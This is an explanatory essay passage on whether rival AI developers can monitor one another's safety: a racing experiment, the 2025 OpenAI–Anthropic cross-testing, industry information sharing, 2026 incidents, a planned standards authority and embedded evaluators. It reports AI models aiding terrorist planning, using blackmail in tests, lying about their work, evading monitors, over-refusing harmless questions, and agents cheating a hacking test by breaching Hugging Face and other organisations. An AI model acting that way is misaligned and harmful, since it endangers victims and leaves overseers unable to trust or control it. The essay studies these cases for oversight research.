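Each participant played the part of a technology company racing against one other. In every round, both chose SAFE, which moved them one step forward, or UNSAFE, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onwards. The winner received 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. Players also earned a few points each round:

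| | Opponent plays SAFE | Opponent plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses SAFE | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses UNSAFE | 2.4 | 2 |

Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which made them lose everything they had earned in the race. A player's chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had played UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum probability of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

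From the second round onwards, people chose UNSAFE 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% maximum groups, compared with 64% in the 10% group. Fernández Domingos and Han had wrongly predicted that people would act more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one. People's willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices.

The rules may help explain why even the highest maximum risk, 90%, deterred so few people. If both players are safe for nine rounds, they tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them plays UNSAFE just once, that player wins the race with only a 10% risk of a setback (90% × 1/9), and their expected payoff rises to about 99 points.

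The opponent's last move was a better predictor. For a player who had just chosen SAFE, the odds of switching to UNSAFE were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played UNSAFE. This result came from an analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han devised after seeing their predictions fail. In the regression they had originally planned, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

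The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing UNSAFE by about a third. That result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen UNSAFE, the pattern disappeared or reversed slightly. The experiment doesn't establish that being behind tempts careful players to take risks, though that may well be true.

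The comparison with the 10% group is also shaky. Fernández Domingos and Han added that group months later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once they accounted for nationality and other differences, the gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

The most interesting result for peer monitoring is that many players seem to have responded to an opponent's careless last move by being careless themselves. They could see exactly what their opponent was doing but could change only their own behaviour. If companies behave the same way, letting them watch one another without any means of stopping a careless one could make the whole industry less safe.

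### From players to companies

An anonymous player competing for a £2 prize over nine rounds is in a very different position from a board deciding whether to release a product worth billions. A company has lawyers, engineers who may object, and a long-term reputation. Some of these would make it more careful than the player, but the much larger prize might make it less careful.

The experiment also can't show that competition makes people reckless, because everyone had a competitor and there was no comparison group of people playing alone. A setback didn't hurt the other player either, so players lacked the main reason real firms have to inspect one another. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring and liability to future versions. It would be useful to let players pay to inspect an opponent, then measure whether they inspect more often when they share the loss from a setback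 and how often they lie about what they find.

In the models and the experiment, every choice is clearly safe or unsafe, so they leave out the hardest part of an inspector's job. At Davis-Besse and Fukushima, the people in charge mostly didn't think they were choosing the unsafe option, and an inspector would have had to work out that they were.

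## AI developers testing one another, and who found the incidents of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for many of the same customers, but in the summer of 2025 each tested the other's AI models for dangerous behaviour. Their researchers had to work out what was unsafe, whereas the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment saw at once whether an opponent had been careless. The companies published their results on 27 August.

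### What the two companies found

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's API, the interface through which paying developers send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some external safety filters that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves and may not apply to products such as ChatGPT, which add instructions and filters.

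In Anthropic's largest test, a version of Claude invented the situations and played the users, producing about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. This reduces the risk of favouritism, but a Claude model may still give higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, report that no model from either company was "egregiously misaligned". They thought o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, often helping simulated users with plainly harmful projects, such as planning terrorist attacks. In most cases a simple request was enough to get this help. Every model except o3 was, to some degree, too eager to agree with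 users.

In a separate set of invented scenarios, o3 used blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to alter the scenarios for these two models, so their figures aren't comparable with those for the others. The model that did best overall also refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of a set of extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions when it tested their factual accuracy without web access. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, answered far more questions but also made up more facts. Claude matched o3's perfect score at keeping a secret password from users. It was not as good as o3 and o4-mini at resisting users who tried to talk it out of its safety training.

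OpenAI also looked for deception. It ran each model 100 times on each of 13 simulated tasks in which the model could gain something by breaking a promise or lying about its work. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 misbehaved least, and there was almost no difference between the two companies' models.

### How much a competitor could see

Neither company knew its competitor's models well. Anthropic ran most of its tests with software it had built for Claude, which almost certainly caused GPT-4o and o3 to make obvious mistakes with their tools in about 6% of conversations. The same problem distorted a test of whether models could carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing. Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the unsuitable software. Anthropic also couldn't use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, and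 it left out o3-pro, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time, because Anthropic's tools didn't support it.

OpenAI had designed nearly all of its deception scenarios to catch its own smaller models, so the scenarios may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. An AI developer's experience seems to transfer to a competitor's system less easily than a nuclear engineer's does.

The results also depended on the test. When Anthropic used a second automated examiner, which investigated each model 50 times, o3 no longer looked better than the Claude models. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

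The exchange worked well at reporting, although competitors might be expected to fail at this step. Anthropic published a report that ranked a competitor's model as equal to or better than its own, and OpenAI praised Claude where it did well. The companies showed each other their results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. Because each was examining the other, both had reason to be fair and also to be lenient, though the published findings about terrorism and blackmail were unflattering.

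The exchange couldn't have stopped a risky deployment, because all the models tested were already on sale. GPT-5 wasn't available during the tests, and OpenAI released it before either report came out. The findings could still help the companies fix their models, but OpenAI wrote that the problems Anthropic found generally matched ones OpenAI was already working on. It found some of Anthropic's unusual scenarios more novel, such as those testing whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative.

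### The second deal

Nobody has announced a second exchange, but OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed one earlier in 2026, this time with a legally binding agreement, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, which summarises in Chinese The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

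Accounts differ on what happened next. On 22 September, Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the negotiations as continuing. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had quietly dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage. The Information's headline used the word "neared", which fits Ehsan's version slightly better, but both writers relied on other people's reporting.

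A long gap wouldn't be surprising. Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they expected such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because the exchanges take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought it would often be easier to publish the tests and let others run them.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

AI developers also cooperate more broadly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit founded in 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all of them signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced models (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*).

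No member has to share anything. The agreement is voluntary, and it covers these kinds of information:

- weaknesses in a model, such as ways around its safeguards;
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they learn from one another only for approved purposes. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine, including better safeguards, better tests and safety research. Warning a regulator or the public about a competitor's model isn't among them. The Forum also argues that sharing information shouldn't trigger a legal duty to report it, because companies would share less if it did. INPO values confidentiality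 too, but has promised to make sure the nuclear regulator hears about serious breaches.

Little is known about how members have used the agreement. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, mentions exchanges of security weaknesses, collections of prompts that get around safeguards, and improved safety procedures. The Forum says these have made members' models safer but gives no figures. The full agreement isn't public, as a participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* complains, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

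In the Forum's best-known reported use, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began in April 2026 to help one another detect Chinese developers who were copying their models' abilities by training on the models' answers. This account comes from *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a marketing blog post citing Bloomberg, so the details deserve some caution. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told a House subcommittee that copying transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. The copied company also loses customers, so members have a commercial reason to cooperate against copying that they lack for examining one another. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust law allows companies to share, an uncertainty that also worried oil companies after the Deepwater Horizon accident.

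### When a careless rival lowers the standard

Companies also watch their rivals to decide how careful to be themselves. Frontier AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards each one requires. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with such a framework in October 2025 referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models. These were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum.

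| Company | What its framework provided in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | It might lower its safeguards if another developer had a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It might lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
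| Meta | It would count a model as critical only if a catastrophe couldn't happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It would consider how much a model added to existing tools, including freely downloadable models |
| Amazon | It would consider how much a model added to public research and existing tools |

OpenAI attached the most conditions. It would have to confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Its first framework, in 2023, had allowed such a change only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with the authorities, but it broadened the provision in October 2024.

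A sensible argument for these clauses is that if a terrorist can already get help from a competitor's unguarded model, putting expensive safeguards on a similar one may prevent very little. But a company that relies on this argument has to know how capable the competitor's model is, how good that model's safeguards are, and whether relaxing the company's own safeguards would add so little risk.

The 2025 exchange could have helped with the first of these. It was much less useful for the second, because each company had switched off some of the safeguards that the other would need to assess. Developers may also keep safeguards secret, so a competitor that sees none may wrongly conclude there are none.

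The third judgement can be wrong even when the facts are right. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with weak safeguards gives one user in a million advice that leads to a serious injury. At a small company with 10 million users, that would be 10 injuries. If a company with 200 million users then adopted the same safeguards, there would be 200 more. Williams and colleagues point out that the number of users matters less for some kinds of deliberate misuse, but even there a terrorist might not know about the small company's model, or might use both models together.

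Decisions that are reasonable for each company can also leave everyone worse off. If one developer drops its safeguards, a second can cite the first to justify dropping its own, and a third can cite both. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer slows this decline but doesn't prevent it, since the other developer may keep getting worse. Williams and colleagues say it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

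In February 2026, Anthropic also changed its pledge to stop developing a model if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version of its framework, it would no longer pause development unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

A company in a close race would therefore carry on, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. If two leading developers both followed this rule, neither would pause unless it was clearly ahead. The rule also depends on each developer knowing how far ahead it is, which is difficult when competitors keep their newest models private. A developer that overestimates a competitor's progress could wrongly decide not to pause. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company may achieve little if less careful competitors keep going. That may well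 be true, but it makes the promise a much weaker safeguard.

Watching competitors can make companies more careful too. Rai reports that after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger safeguards in September 2026, OpenAI indicated that it would support giving independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. A company can match a public promise without knowing anything about a competitor's secret models, but it needs much more information to properly lower its safeguards under one of the clauses. Under commercial pressure, it may be tempted to guess.

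### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

Developers' own AI systems caused several serious incidents in 2026, which makes it possible to check whether competitors are any good at noticing trouble.

From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision.) The agents were trying to cheat on a test of their hacking ability, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, Fortune reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

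Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The victim therefore noticed the attack first. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, documented it only afterwards.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the news about Hugging Face set off a wave of admissions about similar incidents, including the hacking of an Australian government website. An admission suggests that a developer disclosed the incident, but it doesn't establish who found it, because a victim could have noticed it first.

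On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, with the first breach in April (Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The public learned of that breach at least three months after it happened. The test environments should have been sealed off from the internet, but setup mistakes left the models a way to reach it. By October, METR was investigating these incidents too.

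Anthropic's announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face's, and the earlier news may have prompted Anthropic to review its old tests. If so, a competitor's accident helped expose Anthropic's mistakes, even though no competitor had been looking for them.

OpenAI planned to release **GPT-6.1 Astra** to the public in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests in which it didn't reliably stay within its permissions. The Wall Street Journal first reported this on 28 September. OpenAI's staff seem to have recognised the danger and acted on it before release, which makes this the most successful of the four cases.

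| Incident | Who first noticed | How long it took | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face | At most five days from the start; OpenAI took nine to identify its agents | Hugging Face |
| Australian government website | Unclear | Unclear | Apparently a developer |
| Breaches during Anthropic's tests | Unclear, possibly Anthropic | At least three months from the first breach to disclosure | Anthropic |
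| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Before public release | The Wall Street Journal |

No competitor is known to have been the first to notice any of these problems. For Hugging Face and GPT-6.1 Astra, there is good evidence that someone else noticed first, but for the other two there is only a lack of evidence to the contrary. There may also be many more incidents. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state has yet to prove this, but if the number is roughly right, the four cases above are a small and probably unrepresentative sample, and a competitor could have spotted one of the others.

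### Why rivals were badly placed to notice

Access, one of the five steps of detection, explains most of this. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, Anthropic's models caused their breaches in the same way, and GPT-6.1 Astra was not yet public. A competitor with an ordinary API account could have tested OpenAI's commercial models all summer without seeing any of this behavior. The deal the two companies discussed in 2026 wouldn't have helped, because it excluded unreleased models.

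The illustrative monitor described earlier had access to 80% of risky deployments and stopped about one in twelve. With the other steps unchanged, lowering its access to 5% gives:

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.005

It would then stop about one in 190. Better tests or more honest reporting would make little difference, because the monitor would hardly ever see the systems that mattered.

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI worry that even independent evaluators working inside their offices could carry secrets to rivals. A company with that worry will not invite a rival's engineers to watch a training run, since how it trains its newest model may be its most valuable secret.

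Competitors could have read Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, four days before OpenAI identified its agents. But they had no access to OpenAI's test records, without which it would have been very hard to work out whose agents were responsible.

Even with better access, testers would still have to recognise the danger. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much about other settings from test results. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, added that results become less accurate as researchers move from testing one model to testing many that act together. A test of a single model could miss the risk of an attack by hundreds of agents, for example. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic published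 a paper in November 2026 arguing that tests based on a single request may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. If most companies rely on such tests, a visiting competitor is likely to rely on them too.

Even a competitor that recognised a danger could not have made OpenAI or Anthropic stop, and a public warning might have looked like an attack on a rival. The 2025 exchange avoided that impression because both companies had agreed to publish their findings.

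Outside evaluators can see more than competitors can, but the leading developers often use the same ones. OpenAI designed its 2025 deception tests with Apollo Research, whose Marius Hobbhahn also helped arrange OpenAI's exchange with Anthropic. METR has examined incidents at both companies. Someone who works for several developers can spread mistakes as well as lessons. If a contractor set up test environments for two companies and left the same gap in both, each company might be reassured that the other had used the same arrangement.

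Reuters says the companies and evaluators have discussed barring evaluators stationed at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets and make shared mistakes less likely, but it would also keep an evaluator who had just found a problem at one company from checking for it at another.

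## The planned AI standards authority and embedded evaluators

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models voluntarily in 2025, and either could have stopped at any time. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a more permanent arrangement in which a standards body would test the most capable models before release. The US government would oversee the body, and the industry would pay for most of its work.

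In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers, as his example for the standards authority. An AI model would count as "Frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on the authority's benchmarks, regardless of which country it came from or whether people could download it. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

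The body would test models for skill at cyberattacks, biological threats, signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Developers would help design the early tests, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis also suggested the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

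A review shortly before release would miss some of the worst problems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a body that saw only models about to be released might never have examined those agents.

### How the government dropped out

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a joint body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the work a few days later and credited Hassabis with the idea, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

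The companies wanted federal oversight at first. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House drafted an executive order, but that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. The fullest account, 李's Chinese-language *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, says the order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new AI regulation. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

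They decided to go ahead alone. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李, it would:

- support outside testing of models before deployment;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
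- spell out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group thought it lacked the resources to keep up. Membership was also undecided. Meta and many developers of downloadable models were not expected to face the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

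The authority was probably still a plan in early December 2026. There seems to be no public record of a launch, a budget or a chief executive, and a body meant to set public standards would have little reason to launch in secret. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article from 2 December, covers what the companies have done since September and mentions no launch.

### What FINRA can do to a member

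Almost every firm that sells securities to the American public must belong to FINRA. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and an expelled firm generally can't keep selling to the public. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules, inspects FINRA and hears appeals from firms FINRA has punished. FINRA has more than 4,000 staff for a little over 3,000 firms, so it doesn't need to borrow inspectors from rival brokers.

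The AI companies have borrowed the model without its strongest parts. Stan notes that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers. Unless a law backs the authority, a developer could resign or be expelled and go on selling its AI models the next day. Its reputation might suffer, but it would lose much more if big customers or insurers required membership, as the nuclear operators' insurer in effect does.

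A regulator with legal powers may not use them well. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member of FINRA while he ran an enormous fraud, paying old investors with money from new ones. FINRA missed it, partly because the fraud was in his investment advice business, which FINRA didn't regulate. Harry Markopolos, who worked for a competing investment firm, tried to reproduce Madoff's returns so that his employer could offer something similar, and concluded that the returns were impossible. From 2000 onwards, he repeatedly complained to the SEC. The SEC's inspector general later found that the agency had received more than enough detailed complaints to justify a thorough investigation, but had never carried one out before Madoff confessed in December 2008.

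Markopolos's detection of Madoff's fraud is a rare case of a competitor noticing a hidden danger first. He could detect it because Madoff's funds had to show their returns to potential investors, and anyone with the right training could check whether the returns made sense. An AI developer, however, doesn't have to show anyone a model it is still training.

### What competitors may lawfully agree

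The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements on prices, or on how to divide up customers, without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge most other cooperation by weighing its benefits to competition against its harm.

AI developers can therefore tell one another about a new way around a safeguard, or publish a common safety test, with fairly little risk. Discussing prices or release dates is much riskier. But safety information can also reveal commercial plans, since a company that shares test results for an unreleased model shows that the model is nearly ready.

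Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In the 1970s, an American engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, reasoning that antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and that only Congress can decide otherwise. If three AI developers privately agreed to delay their next models, they would have trouble defending the agreement on the ground that a race might get people killed.

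Suspicion of such agreements has some basis. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American car makers of using their joint work on pollution controls to delay them, and the companies settled.

Setting standards is safer, but a competitor can abuse the process. In 1971 an executive at the leading maker of a boiler safety device sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which wrote the boiler code. He helped arrange an official letter suggesting that a smaller rival's device was unsafe, and his company's salesmen used the letter to discourage the rival's customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982. If an AI standards body's committees included employees of its member companies, those employees would face the same temptation whenever they reviewed a competitor's model.

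A 2004 law reduces the damages that a standards body can face if it notifies the government of its work. The body's process has to be open and balanced and allow appeals, so a body that three companies ran for themselves might not qualify. The law protects only the body, not the companies that take part in it.

The hardest case is a rule that no member may release a model until it passes the authority's tests. The members would call this product certification, but an excluded rival might call it a boycott or an agreement to limit what reaches the market. A court would probably ask whether the tests measured real dangers and whether newcomers could take them on equal terms. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance for its view of a particular plan, but the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.

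Competitors face much less antitrust risk when they jointly ask the government to impose rules on them, because the law protects lobbying. Courts have also exempted much of the securities industry's self-regulation from antitrust law because the SEC supervises it. By going ahead without the government, the AI companies may have lost the antitrust protection FINRA has when it expels people.

### The cartel objection

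Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but, CNA reports, he worries about who will write the rules, who will have a say in them and whom they will protect.

The cost of testing is one reason for a small company to worry. Suppose the authority's tests cost a developer $20 million per model. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but 10% for one with $200 million. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made this complaint about the audits that Amodei wants Congress to require. He called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain.

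The large developers also have a commercial motive. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that he thinks many of their safety views are genuine, but that their businesses are vulnerable to cheaper models. Mozilla estimated in September that downloadable models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones.

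Hassabis would deal with the cost by exempting every model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. A company rich enough to train one of the world's most capable models can presumably afford to have it tested. He would also put independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board. His proposal handles cost well but is weaker on who writes the rules, because the working group so far consists of the three companies with the most to gain.

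The exemption also has a drawback. People who work on AI safety have long argued that small downloadable models pose their own danger, since users can remove the safeguards. If Mozilla is right, a model about as capable as one the authority has held back could be available to download a few months later. Any rule light enough to satisfy Cohere might not address this problem.

The critics have commercial interests too. Cohere competes with all three companies, and Nvidia, whose chief executive has dismissed the warnings about AI as irresponsible, would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. These interests don't make Gomez wrong, but open committees, published tests and a right of appeal would address most of his complaint. The authority would need roughly the same safeguards to be safe under antitrust law.

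### METR's six researchers inside Anthropic

While the authority was still a plan, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, roughly equal to those of its own risk assessment teams (CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

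METR has the highest of three levels of access:

| Level | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish | Known evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| Second | More information | Its findings, without approval but with some redactions | None announced |
| Third | Nearly what an employee can see | Much the same as the second level | METR |

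Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This discourages Anthropic from removing something just because it is embarrassing.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Model architecture could matter for safety. If Anthropic changed a model's design in a way that made its reasoning harder to monitor, for example, METR would very much want to know how. One person familiar with past dealings told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that there have been recurring disputes over this kind of information, which companies regard as intellectual property but evaluators need to judge risk.

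Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic seems to have conceded much of this control, at least to METR. OpenAI has promised a similar scheme, according to UA.News. METR has proposed terms for all developers: private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and the limits of its access.

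### Whether six people are enough

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the way regulators station permanent examiners in large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case, because a big bank gets teams of examiners who rotate and follow decades of established practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while something important goes unread.

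The six evaluators may not need to read everything. Suppose they can examine a fifth of the company's risky decisions, chosen at random. If careless work has affected four of the company's risky decisions, the chance of finding at least one of the four is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. If the company has made only one dangerous mistake, the chance of finding it is 20%. A small team can therefore be quite good at discovering bad habits but still miss a single error that causes a disaster.

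METR's team outnumbers the two resident inspectors at an American nuclear plant. But those inspectors can call on the rest of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the reactor they watch changes little from year to year.

Embedded evaluators are probably affordable. If each researcher costs $500,000 a year in pay and support (again an illustrative figure), METR's team would cost $3 million a year. Similar teams at six companies would cost $18 million, about a sixth of what nuclear operators spend on their joint inspectorate, INPO. Finding qualified people may be much harder, since most of them can earn more by building the models.

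### Friends, funders and who picks the examiner

Because of the same shortage, evaluators and developers tend to know one another. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, for which Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, recommended about $1.5 million in 2022. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and the sister of its chief executive.

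李 lists METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, as possible scientific advisers to the planned authority, though some people on the list had not yet been approached. If Barnes took the post, she would help set standards for evaluators while running one.

METR's record is the best reply. According to METR, one of its researchers finished three weeks of attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents in March 2026, and found several new weaknesses. Two months later, METR (2026) published a review of the part of an Anthropic risk report about AI that speeds up AI research, and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the results were little use for judging the overall risk because of the small sample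 and how the questions were framed.

A captured evaluator would be unlikely to have published that criticism. But criticising an argument is easier than telling a company full of friends that it must abandon a product, and METR hasn't publicly had to do that at Anthropic.

The more serious weakness is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them. Even if METR would never soften a report to keep its position, a company can pick a gentler evaluator next time, and other evaluators will notice that the strict one was replaced. The planned authority could help by certifying auditors, but then the companies being examined would control certification instead of appointment. It would be better if someone else assigned evaluators, or at least if a company needed outside permission to dismiss one.

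### The White House Accord and its deadlines

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. They promised to strengthen their internal controls and submit to outside auditors. The accord covers more of the industry than the planned authority does, because Meta and Nvidia signed it even though their chief executives had opposed a government-backed regulator.

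On 3 December the companies met Trump administration officials and agreed on dates:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when they will introduce technical controls that monitor their models |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
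| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance |

The list comes from the White House's statement, as CNA reports it. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the part about technical controls more fully. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", a description that fits the attack on Hugging Face well. But the companies have promised only a roadmap and a timeline for these controls by the end of December.

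Each company's deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before its deadline for the minimum standards, which is a little odd. This order could be useful if the auditor helps write the standards. Otherwise, the auditor will be hired to check compliance with rules that the company hasn't finished. The companies also choose their own auditors, and the White House statement doesn't mention a penalty for missing a deadline.

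### Which of the five steps improve

The planned authority would be a form of peer monitoring, since competitors would fund and control it. METR's work at Anthropic is third-party evaluation, and so is an external audit under the Accord if the auditor isn't a rival. If the authority certified auditors, the arrangement would combine peer monitoring with third-party evaluation, because outsiders would conduct the audits but competitors would decide who was qualified.

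| Arrangement | Steps it could improve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Authority's common tests | Looking and recognising | May see models only shortly before release |
| Authority's incident rules | Reporting | No known penalty for silence |
| METR at Anthropic | Access, looking and reporting | Can't stop a deployment |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Recognising biological and chemical dangers | Needs permission to publish |
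| Auditors under the Accord | Access and looking | Terms of access not yet public |
| Board committees under the Accord | Timely response | Members answer to the company |

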